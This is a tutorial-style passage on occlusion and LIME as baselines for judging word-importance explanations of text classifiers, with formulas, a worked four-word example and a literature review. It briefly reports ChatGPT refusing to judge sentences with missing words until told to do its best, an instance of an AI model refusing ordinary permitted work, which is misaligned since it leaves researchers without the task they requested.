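# Occlusion and LIME as baselines for judging explanations of text classifiers

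## Word-importance explanations and why they need baselines

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a particular review was classified as unfavourable. Word-importance explanations are one attempt to explain such decisions, by giving each word in the text a score for how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. Occlusion and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two established ways of computing these scores. Researchers also use them as baselines, which are reference methods for judging newer kinds of explanation.

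### Labels, scores and saliency maps

A classifier gives each class a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of that class, and returns the class with the highest score as the label. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates this with sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with human labels. The classifier correctly labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with a score of 0.91. It mislabels "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", giving the correct negative class a score of only 0.18. Explanations mostly use the score because small changes to the text can affect it without changing the label. For example, removing one word from the first sentence will probably leave the label positive, but the score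 may well fall below 0.91.

A saliency map gives each word of an input a score for its importance to the prediction. For a text x of d words and a class c, the map E(x, c) consists of d real numbers. The definition has to include the class because one would expect "handsome", in the sentence about the suspense drama, to count towards the positive class and against the negative one. Some methods produce signed scores that can express this, and others report only the size of the effect. The term was used for images before it was used for text. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps with one value for each pixel of a photograph. Other authors call the scores feature attributions, or heat-maps when they print them as colours over the text.

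Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that saliency maps are the right tool for a developer who wants to know which words were relevant to a prediction. They also concede that a set of separate word scores is an explanation only "in a very narrow sense". Such scores cannot show that two words worked together, or that one made the other redundant.

Occlusion and LIME are post-hoc methods that explain a model after training and place no requirements on its design. Intrinsic explanations instead come from models that developers design so that part of the model's own computation can serve as the explanation. Post-hoc methods are useful for investigating a model after something has gone wrong, and they cannot make a classifier less accurate because they don't change it. Critics say that these methods often produce false explanations, and doubt that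 a model can be explained well if it wasn't designed to be explained. Madsen and colleagues call this a valid concern, but defend post-hoc methods mainly because they adapt to far more tasks.

A method needs only black-box access if it just sends texts to the classifier and reads the outputs. *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanation methods, counts a method as black-box even if it reads the classifier's probabilities, though some methods don't need them. Someone who sees only labels can detect an edit's effect only when it changes the predicted label. A method can be post-hoc without being black-box, for example if it reads the internal numbers of a trained network, which requires far more access.

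### Faithfulness and plausibility

A word-importance map can look sensible and still be wrong about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, similarly worry that an unfaithful explanation of a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases can make biased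 or arbitrary reasoning look principled.

A word-importance map can also look implausible but describe the classifier accurately. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME's map of one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. These words don't explain how Christianity differs from atheism, but the map is quite credible as an account of the classifier, because "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A reader who judged maps by their plausibility would have rejected this one and continued to trust the classifier.

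Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. They argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also don't accept the fact that people perform better with explanations as evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system might highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning.

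Human annotations of the important words also fail as a standard for judging explanations, because an explanation has to account for the classifier's mistakes too. In "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", an annotator would presumably mark "unfulfilling". The classifier called the sentence positive, so a faithful explanation might well rank "handsome" highest.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means a determined critic can always find an input where it departs from what the model did. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. When faithfulness is a matter of degree, one method's score means little without another method's score to compare it with.

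### Comparison without an answer key

For most classifiers in real use, no list of the true reasons for their predictions exists. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about complex models in general, and *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) makes it in a study of ChatGPT. Researchers therefore cannot check a new word-importance map against a known correct answer.

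According to Madsen and colleagues, researchers instead test the method on a model simple enough to interpret without help, such as logistic regression, or state axioms that a good method should satisfy. They also compare it with random explanations and with other post-hoc methods. Beating random explanations shows only that the maps contain some information about the classifier. Deletion tests, which remove the top-ranked words and record how far the classifier's score falls, also need a second method for comparison, because a fall of 0.3 is large or small only relative to the fall that another ranking produces.

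*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is an early example of occlusion used as a baseline. Attention is a mechanism in many language networks that weights each word when combining the words into a single representation. Many researchers had treated these weights as a saliency map that the model already provided. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures, one based on gradients and the other on leaving out each word in turn (leave-one-out, another name for occlusion). They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists rank the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Agreement between attention and leave-one-out averaged 0.34 for one class and 0.33 for the other on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and 0.30 and 0.31 on the longer IMDB film reviews. Leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with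 attention, by more than 0.2 on average, so not every pair of methods agrees as poorly as attention and leave-one-out.

They chose these measures for comparison because each has "known semantics". A leave-one-out score, for example, has an exact definition, whether or not it is a good explanation. They added that such measures are not enough on their own to interpret a neural network. The result therefore shows only that, in the recurrent networks they trained, attention ranked the words quite differently from a well-defined measure. It does not show that the leave-one-out ranking was correct.

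Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers who check attention by its agreement with gradient measures don't just use the gradient measures. The same question applies to any explanation graded by its agreement with a baseline. One fair answer is that some explanations take little extra computation, such as those a language model writes along with its own answers. Another is that a disagreement with the baseline can itself be worth a closer look.

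Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed in some way. Such disagreement is a reason to use more than one baseline, because a researcher who compares a new explanation only with occlusion cannot tell whether it differs from occlusion in particular or from other methods too.

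### Why occlusion and LIME fill the role

Occlusion removes one word at a time and scores it by how much the classifier's output changes. LIME repeatedly removes random groups of words from the text, records the output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. A word's score is its coefficient in that model. Both methods require only query access to the classifier, so they work on a random forest, a neural network or a commercial service.

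Gradient methods score a word by how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the word inside the network, so they need access to the network's internals. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each word its Shapley value, which is the weighted average change in the output when the word is added to each subset of the other words.

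Access has become more important with language models that companies offer only through an API, which takes in text and returns a result. Huang and colleagues could not compute gradient maps for ChatGPT, and used occlusion and LIME for comparison. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) still describe perturbation, or changing the input and observing the output, as the main way to explain closed models.

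Picov and Goru also used leave-one-out as the baseline for a variant of LIME. They tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting passages, and scored whole sentences instead of words. They used F1 to measure overlap with the sentences that annotators had marked as supporting the answer, where 1 is a perfect match. For items with nine to eleven sentences, the LIME variant reached an F1 of 0.46 and leave-one-out 0.27. With two or three sentences, the gap narrowed to 0.93 against 0.85. The 0.46 would look poor without the baseline's 0.27 for comparison. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, however, the comparison measures plausibility, because people chose the supporting sentences.

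Query access does not always include probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats those of GPT-4o-Mini, a commercial model behind an API, as unavailable. LIME then has to send each altered prompt, collect a new answer, and measure its similarity to the original answer with BERTScore, so its linear model explains the similarity between two texts. Picov and Goru warn that this similarity is a noisy target, because a small change to the prompt can produce a very different answer. LIME does not need this workaround for a classifier that returns a probability.

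### A four-word example

An invented classifier, small enough to write out in full, makes the two methods easier to follow. The text is "superb brilliant tight film", and the score is for the positive class. It starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.7 if the text contains "superb" or "brilliant", and having both brings no more than having one. It rises by a further 0.1 if the text contains "tight". As a formula:

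f(x) = 0.1 + 0.7 · max(s, b) + 0.1 · t

Here s, b and t stand for "superb", "brilliant" and "tight", and each is 1 if the word is present and 0 if absent. The word "film" does not appear in the formula. The full text scores 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the label is positive. An empty text scores 0.1.

Here, unusually, we know the classifier's whole rule, but it is still hard to say which word matters most to the score of 0.9. Either word alone would have raised the score by 0.7, so we have to decide how to divide the credit for that single rise between them.

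## Computing an occlusion map and choosing how to remove a word

For a text x and a word w, the occlusion score is:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here f is the classifier's score for one class, usually the class it predicted. We first compute f for the full text. We then delete the first word, compute f for the shortened text, and subtract the new score from the original. We restore the word and repeat this for each of the other words. A positive result means that the text scores higher with the word than without it, and a negative result means the opposite.

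Occlusion takes d + 1 queries for a text of d words. The film-review sentences that Huang and colleagues gave to ChatGPT averaged about 18 words, so a typical sentence needed about 19 queries. The standard LIME software makes 5,000 queries per text by default.

When the classifier is a language model, the prompt is part of the classifier, so every query has to use the same prompt. To score "like" in "I really like this movie", Huang and colleagues sent ChatGPT "I really this movie" with the same instructions they used for the full sentence. Those instructions asked for an explanation, which they ignored when scoring the word. If they had dropped that request, they could not have told whether the missing word or the new prompt had changed the answer. They also told ChatGPT to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense, because without that guidance it sometimes refused to judge a sentence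 with words missing.

The four-word example from the previous section needs five queries:

| Text sent | Score | Missing word | Occlusion score of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb brilliant tight film | 0.9 | none | |
| brilliant tight film | 0.9 | superb | 0 |
| superb tight film | 0.9 | brilliant | 0 |
| superb brilliant film | 0.8 | tight | 0.1 |
| superb brilliant tight | 0.9 | film | 0 |

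Only "tight" gets any credit. "Superb" and "brilliant" can each substitute for the other, so both score zero, the same as "film", which the classifier ignores. The arithmetic is correct, because occlusion measures the effect of removing a word while every other word stays. A zero means that removing that word alone doesn't change the classifier's score for this text, but the word may still contribute to the prediction. The occlusion scores also need not add up to any particular total. Here they sum to 0.1, although the full text scores 0.8 more than an empty one.

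### Origins of the method

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a method that varied one input feature at a time. They scored a feature by the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when that feature took other values. This suits tabular data, where a model that takes age as an input must be given a value for it. *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, a package for the R programming language, includes the method. According to the package's documentation, the method is fast but may miss explanations that are expressed redundantly in the model. This can happen when a text contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and either word is enough for the prediction. The package also offers a slower method that samples from all subsets of the features.

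Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, occluded, or covered, parts of photographs to test whether an image classifier recognised the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible.

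In a picture of a car from "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel had the largest effect on the classifier's output. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature would have picked the text instead of the wheel, so it is worth measuring the output directly.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text. They erased whole words, units inside the network, and single numbers in word vectors. To score a word, they measured the relative change in −log P when it was erased, where P is the probability of the correct label, and averaged this change over all test sentences containing the word. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign to the results in its tables, where important words score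 positive.) In a network that reads each sentence in both directions, "masterpiece" scored 104, the highest of any word, but it scored only 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. Because the scores are averages, they describe a word's usual effect on a classifier and cannot explain any single prediction.

Li and colleagues used negative scores to find the causes of mistakes. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, so the network did much better without it. Other words with large negative scores included "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where the context reverses the word's usual sentiment.

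They also trained a second model, by reinforcement learning, to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. This model can find groups of words that occlusion misses. In the running example, deleting any single word leaves the score at 0.8 or higher, but deleting "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers it to 0.2 and changes the label to negative.

### Choosing the score and the unit

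Probability is a convenient choice for f because it is easy to read and some services return it, but equal falls in probability can represent very different changes in the evidence. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 multiplies the combined probability of the other classes by five, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 multiplies it by only 1.1. Log-odds, defined as log₂(p / (1 − p)), reflect this difference. On this scale, the first fall is 2.4 and the second is 0.24.

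Switching from probability to log-odds does not change the order of the signed scores within one text, because the original score is the same for every word and log-odds rise with probability. The choice does matter when averaging scores over many texts or ranking words by absolute effect. The relative measure that Li and colleagues used is even more sensitive to confident predictions. A fall from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a relative change in log-probability of over 100, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 gives about 1. A few confident predictions can therefore dominate a word's average.

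Neural networks compute raw class scores, called logits, before converting them to probabilities. Measuring the effect of occlusion on a single logit is risky, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift cancels out in the margin, which is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's and is zero exactly when the two classes tie. The margin is most useful with three or more classes, since with two it is the same as the log-odds, apart from the base of the logarithm.

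The next choice is whether to remove tokens or whole words. Language models receive text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Removing the token "un" from "unfulfilling" leaves "fulfilling", so the resulting score is a poor measure of the whole word's importance. Whole words are usually better for comparing maps, since people and language models tend to name words in their explanations.

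Removing whole phrases is useful when removing single words barely changes the score. But someone has to decide where each phrase begins and ends, and the map no longer distinguishes the words inside it. PR-LIME, a 2025 variant of LIME, masks whole phrases.

When a word such as "funny" occurs twice in a text, you can remove the copies one at a time or together. If you remove one at a time, the remaining copy may keep the classifier's score high, so both copies get occlusion scores close to zero. Removing them together avoids this, but gives one occlusion score to uses that may have opposite effects, as in "the trailer is funny but the film is not funny". Either convention is reasonable as long as both maps in a comparison follow it.

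### Ways of removing a word

A classifier can only score an actual input, so computing f(x without w) requires choosing an input to replace the original text. LIME and deletion tests require the same choice.

The simplest option is to delete the word. Removing "unfulfilling" from "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" leaves "handsome but suspense drama". Deletion works with any classifier that accepts text, and Huang and colleagues chose it for ChatGPT, but it often makes the text ungrammatical.

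Another option is to replace the word with a mask token, which keeps the other words in their original positions. Many text classifiers are adapted from BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, and the mask token is the placeholder that marked those words during training. Masking is less useful with a commercial service, which may treat the placeholder as ordinary characters.

Another option is to replace the word with a neutral filler, such as a token that stands for unknown words or, for someone with access to the network, a vector of zeros. An ordinary word can work too, but it is hard to be sure that any word is neutral. For example, the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined had learned to associate the seemingly harmless word "Posting" with atheism.

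Finally, a language model can fill the gap with a plausible word, as in "handsome but conventional suspense drama". The sentence stays fluent, but the score now depends partly on which word the model chose.

### The out-of-distribution problem

An out-of-distribution input is a text unlike those in the classifier's training data, and "handsome but suspense drama" may well be one. A common worry is that the score falls because the text is strange, and that occlusion then attributes the fall to the missing word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak as it stands. For a particular trained classifier, removing the word caused the output to change, since nothing else differed. A different classifier, trained on such broken texts, might have reacted differently.

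Their own argument is that readers expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on inputs unlike anything in that data, the output also depends on arbitrary factors such as the random initialization.

They illustrate this with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token always leaves a text containing only that token, which never occurred in the training data. If the classifier happens to score the mask token 0.2, a word that scores 0.9 gets an occlusion score of 0.7. If a different random initialization had made the mask token score 0.8, the same word would get an occlusion score of 0.1, even if the classifier had learned the same thing about the word.

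Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten random seeds each, on the sentiment of film reviews and on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each method, and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how far out of distribution the altered texts were.

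The two best methods were using the mask token and changing the network's attention mask so that the network could not attend to the missing tokens. The better of these beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 percentage points, for RoBERTa on SNLI. On film reviews, plain deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa, and a zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Averaging over words that a language model proposed was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

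The poor result for infilling is surprising, because the other methods leave visible gaps. Accuracy may be a bad proxy here. When half of a review is missing, a language model can turn it into a fluent review with the opposite opinion. A classifier that judges the new review correctly will still count as wrong, because the experiment keeps the original label. The comparison also has limited use for black-box work, since changing the attention mask requires access to the network.

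Hase and colleagues recommend training the classifier on incomplete texts so that such inputs are no longer unusual. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It made the BERT classifiers for SNLI up to 22.9 points more robust to missing tokens, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Developers can do this before releasing a classifier, but researchers studying another company's system cannot. Retraining also produces a new classifier, whose maps may not describe the old one.

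### Infilling and easily guessed words

Even if infilling keeps a sentence fluent, it can hide a word's importance. Kim and colleagues proposed a method called input marginalization in 2020, and Harbecke and Alt developed a similar approach in the same year. BERT suggests words for the gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over the suggestions, giving more weight to those that BERT considers likely. For a word w, with v standing for each suggestion, the average is:

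m(w) = Σ p(v | x without w) · f(x with v in place of w)

The word's score is the log-odds of f(x) minus the log-odds of m(w). This resembles the 2008 method, with BERT supplying the replacement words.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a serious flaw in it. BERT's suggestions include the original word, often with a very high probability. If that probability is p, and r is the average output over the other suggestions, the difference before conversion to log-odds is:

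f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · r] = (1 − p) · (f(x) − r)

Since f(x) and r both lie between 0 and 1, the difference cannot exceed 1 − p. One of their examples is the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT assigns the missing "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the difference is at most 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on the word. Log-odds can magnify such a small difference only if the classifier's output is very close to 0 or 1.

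Pham and colleagues confirmed the problem by giving the last layer of their classifiers random weights. In three randomised versions, "hot" and "air" still scored close to zero. Across the film reviews, randomisation changed the sign of a word's score 62% of the time for input marginalization and 71% for occlusion. A larger change is better because a map should depend on the classifier it describes. Easily guessed words are also common. BERT correctly guessed about 49% of missing words in film reviews, 60% in SNLI's sentence pairs and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with much longer texts.

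Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization beat versions of occlusion that replace a word with a filler. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result but showed that it depended on how the test removed words. The test replaced the top-ranked words one by one with BERT's top prediction and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output, where a smaller area is better. On film reviews, input marginalization scored 0.492 and occlusion by deletion scored 0.507. When the test deleted the words instead, occlusion scored 0.424 and input marginalization 0.473. Each method beat the other on the test that removed words the same way it did.

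They therefore added a test in which they removed the top-ranked words from the training texts and retrained the classifier each time. Removing 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when occlusion ranked them and to 76.2% when input marginalization did. A larger fall indicates a better ranking, and this difference was statistically significant. The differences at 20% and 30% were not significant, nor were any when BERT replaced the words. These results are modest evidence for occlusion, but they don't support the claim that infilling improves it.

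Pham and colleagues then measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on the altered texts themselves, in percentage points:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that occlusion hardly needs realistic replacements, because deleting one word lowers accuracy so little. But accuracy changes only when predicted labels change, and smaller distortions of the score could still reorder the words in an occlusion map when most of their scores are close together. The case for infilling is stronger with LIME, whose altered texts lack about half their tokens on average. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, the maps did slightly but consistently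 better in the retraining tests, but they agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important.

### Controlled infilling in LIME-LLM

Recent methods use larger language models to write LIME's altered texts. In LLiMe (Angiulli and colleagues, 2025), a language model freely paraphrases the original text. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a paraphrase may change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the classifier. When they ran LLiMe on HateXplain, a collection of toxic posts, it also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

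LIME-LLM is more restrictive. It selects which words to mask, then has a language model write exactly one new text for that selection. The other words must stay unchanged, and new words may appear only in the gaps. The classifier scores the result, and LIME fits its linear model as usual.

Half of the new texts are neutral, meaning the language model fills the gaps with words that should preserve the classifier's original label. The other half are boundary texts, whose new words should push the classifier towards a different label. Mihaila and colleagues found that language models tend to choose near-synonyms for boundary texts, such as "poor" for "terrible" when "great" is needed, so their prompt forbids synonyms for important masked words.

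Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 texts for each explanation, all in response to a single prompt. The classifier therefore scores far fewer texts than LIME's default of 5,000, though running the language model takes additional compute. Texts closer to the original get more weight in the fit, as in ordinary LIME. Closeness is the average of two similarities, one based on shared words and the other on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning.

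The boundary texts address the weakness that Pham and colleagues found, since the original word can no longer reappear in place of the mask. They also change what the score means. Replacing "terrible" with its opposite, "great", will usually change the classifier's output more than deleting "terrible" would, so the sizes of LIME-LLM's scores are not directly comparable with those from plain deletion.

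For boundary texts, LIME-LLM prefers to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. This takes fewer queries when the classifier relies on the words one would expect. It could work badly when the classifier relies on a word like "Posting", which a language model would have no obvious reason to replace with a word that points to the other class. Mihaila and colleagues tested the method only on 150 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so their results provide little evidence of how well it explains a classifier's mistakes.

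## Computing a LIME map

Occlusion removes only one word at a time, whereas LIME also removes many at once. LIME then fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the classifier's scores for the altered texts. The surrogate predicts each score by adding the coefficients of the remaining words to an intercept.

### The original formulation

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

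L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g reproduces the classifier's score f on altered copies of the text, and π gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Ω penalizes complexity to keep g simple enough for a person to read. The only input to g is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present, even if the classifier uses word vectors or other features that people cannot interpret.

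The definition also allows g to be a small decision tree, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models. For text, they limited g to K words by making Ω infinite for any model that uses more. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so they chose the words with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted an ordinary least-squares model to the chosen words. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

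The surrogate only has to match the classifier near the text being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is highly non-linear even in that region, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

### The algorithm in the software

The LIME software differs from the 2016 paper in several details. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the default code for text as of October 2020. That description should still fit the version most people install, because the latest release on the *lime* page of piwheels, a Python package repository, dates from June 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* entry lists a change to the source repository in July 2024, which could affect anyone who installs from there.

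For a text with d distinct words, the code works as follows:

1. Draw a number s at random from 1 to d, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Send the shortened text to the classifier and record its score.
4. Give the copy a weight that depends on how many words are missing.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 texts, counting the original, which is always included.
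6. Fit a linear model to the 5,000 scores by weighted ridge regression.

LIME first draws the number of words to delete, so a copy of a 20-word text is as likely to lack one word as ten or all twenty. If each word instead had an even chance of deletion, most copies would lack around ten. For a text of d words, one LIME copy in d is empty on average.

The weight depends on the cosine distance between two lists, one with a 1 for every word of the original text and one with a 0 for each missing word. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. For a copy with s of d words missing, this gives:

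distance = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

weight = exp(−distance² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν (0.25 by default) sets how quickly the weight falls as more words go missing. At the default, a copy that lacks a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87, and one that lacks half has a weight of 0.50. For an 18-word film review, the weighted average number of missing words is five or six, so the neighbourhood that LIME calls local is quite broad. The weight also doesn't depend on which words are missing, so a copy that lacks only "not" has the same weight as one that lacks only "the".

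Two conventions can cause mistakes. The code multiplies cosine distances by 100, so the default width of 0.25 appears as 25. The 2016 paper's formula, exp(−distance²/width²), also lacks a factor of 2. *LIME with code*, a Korean blog post that runs the software's steps one at a time, takes the square root of this expression, which is the same as halving the exponent. With a width of 0.25, the paper's formula gives a copy with half its words missing a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50.

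The regression then chooses the intercept β₀ and the word coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise:

Σᵢ weightᵢ · (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's score for copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if copy i contains word j and 0 otherwise. The last term is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its default strength is λ = 1, which is tiny compared with a sum over 5,000 copies if the text has only a few dozen distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore leave the penalty out of their analysis.

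### Feature selection and other settings

The defaults listed above (5,000 samples, a width of 25, cosine distance and ridge regression) match the LIME package's documentation. The package also selects which words to report, a step the list omits. By default, it reports at most ten. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds words to the surrogate one at a time (forward selection). If the user asks for more, it fits a surrogate to all the words and keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients. In both cases, it then fits a new surrogate to the chosen words alone. The 2016 paper instead selects words with lasso, which the package still offers as an option.

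LIME's default setting is a poor choice for comparing maps because it scores at most ten words. In an 18-word review, eight words get no score, so a measure that compares the order of all the words cannot rank them. Treating the missing scores as zeros would be wrong, because leaving a word out does not show that it has no effect. Setting the feature selection option to "none" gives every word a score.

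At this step, *LIME with code* mistakenly sorts the words by position instead of by coefficient, so the "important" words in its final map, which include "your", "Sorry" and "forgot", are just the last ten distinct words of the message. The package's own selection function is a better choice for anyone adapting the post.

Another setting controls whether LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, which it does by default. The documentation advises changing this only if the classifier uses word order in some way, as most neural text classifiers do. With the setting changed, each occurrence gets its own score, and LIME replaces removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the package, makes this change by default, while ferret, another wrapper, masks tokens. Two studies that report using LIME with default settings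 may therefore have removed words in different ways.

The LIME software splits text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. "Isn't" becomes "Isn" and "t", each with its own coefficient. An occlusion map of the same text needs the same splits, or the two maps will score different lists of words.

### LIME scores for the four-word example

"Superb brilliant tight film" has only fifteen altered copies, so we can calculate its LIME map without random sampling. As the number of samples grows, each copy's share of them approaches a fixed value. The table lists this share for each copy, along with the copy's weight at the default bandwidth.

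| Words missing | Number of copies | Classifier's scores | Share of samples per copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 1/24 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 1/16 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.0003 |

The 0.2 in the two-word row is the score for "tight film", the only copy in that row with neither "superb" nor "brilliant". The empty text makes up a quarter of the samples, but its weight is so small that it hardly affects the result.

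How much each copy counts in the regression is its share times its weight. Without the ridge penalty, the best surrogate's weighted errors add up to zero over all the copies, and also over the copies that contain any given word.

We can reduce the number of unknowns before solving. "Superb" and "brilliant" play the same role in the classifier's formula, so they share a coefficient, u. The formula adds 0.1 for "tight" whatever other words are present, which a linear model can reproduce exactly. The coefficient of "tight" is therefore 0.1 more than v, the coefficient of "film". Once we subtract that 0.1 from the scores of the copies containing "tight", the condition gives three equations, with c as the intercept:

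All copies: 0.3763c + 0.4676u + 0.4676v = 0.2745

Copies with "superb": 0.2338c + 0.3631u + 0.2585v = 0.1870

Copies with "film": 0.2338c + 0.2585u + 0.3631v = 0.1664

The combined weight of all the copies is 0.3763. The copies that contain a particular word have a combined weight of 0.2338, and those that contain two particular words have a combined weight of 0.1293. The other numbers on the left are sums of these, and the numbers on the right are weighted sums of the classifier's scores. Solving the equations with unrounded numbers gives c = 0.348, u = 0.252 and v = 0.055.

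At infinite bandwidth every copy has a weight of 1, and the same calculation gives the last column of this table:

| Word | LIME score, ν = 0.25 | LIME score, infinite bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.252 | 0.408 |
| brilliant | 0.252 | 0.408 |
| tight | 0.155 | 0.158 |
| film | 0.055 | 0.058 |

With 5,000 samples, the ridge penalty would change the scores in the middle column by about 0.001. Random sampling, which a later section covers, would also make the scores from an actual run differ slightly.

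"Superb" and "brilliant" now come first, although occlusion gave them both zero. "Film" also has a positive score, even though the classifier ignores it. LIME first draws the number of words to remove, so the presence of "film" is correlated with the presence of other words. A linear model cannot express the rule that either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough, and the regression uses "film" to offset part of the resulting error. If LIME removed each word independently with the same probability and weighted every copy equally, "film" would score exactly zero.

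In the supplement to their paper, Mardaoui and Garreau mention a proof that LIME for tabular data gives zero to any feature the model ignores. They could not prove the same for text, and the four-word example shows that it isn't always true. The error shrinks quickly in longer texts. If the same rule applied to a text of d words, each ignored word would score 0.7/(d(d − 1)) at infinite bandwidth, which is less than 0.002 for 20 words.

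### Checking how well the surrogate fits

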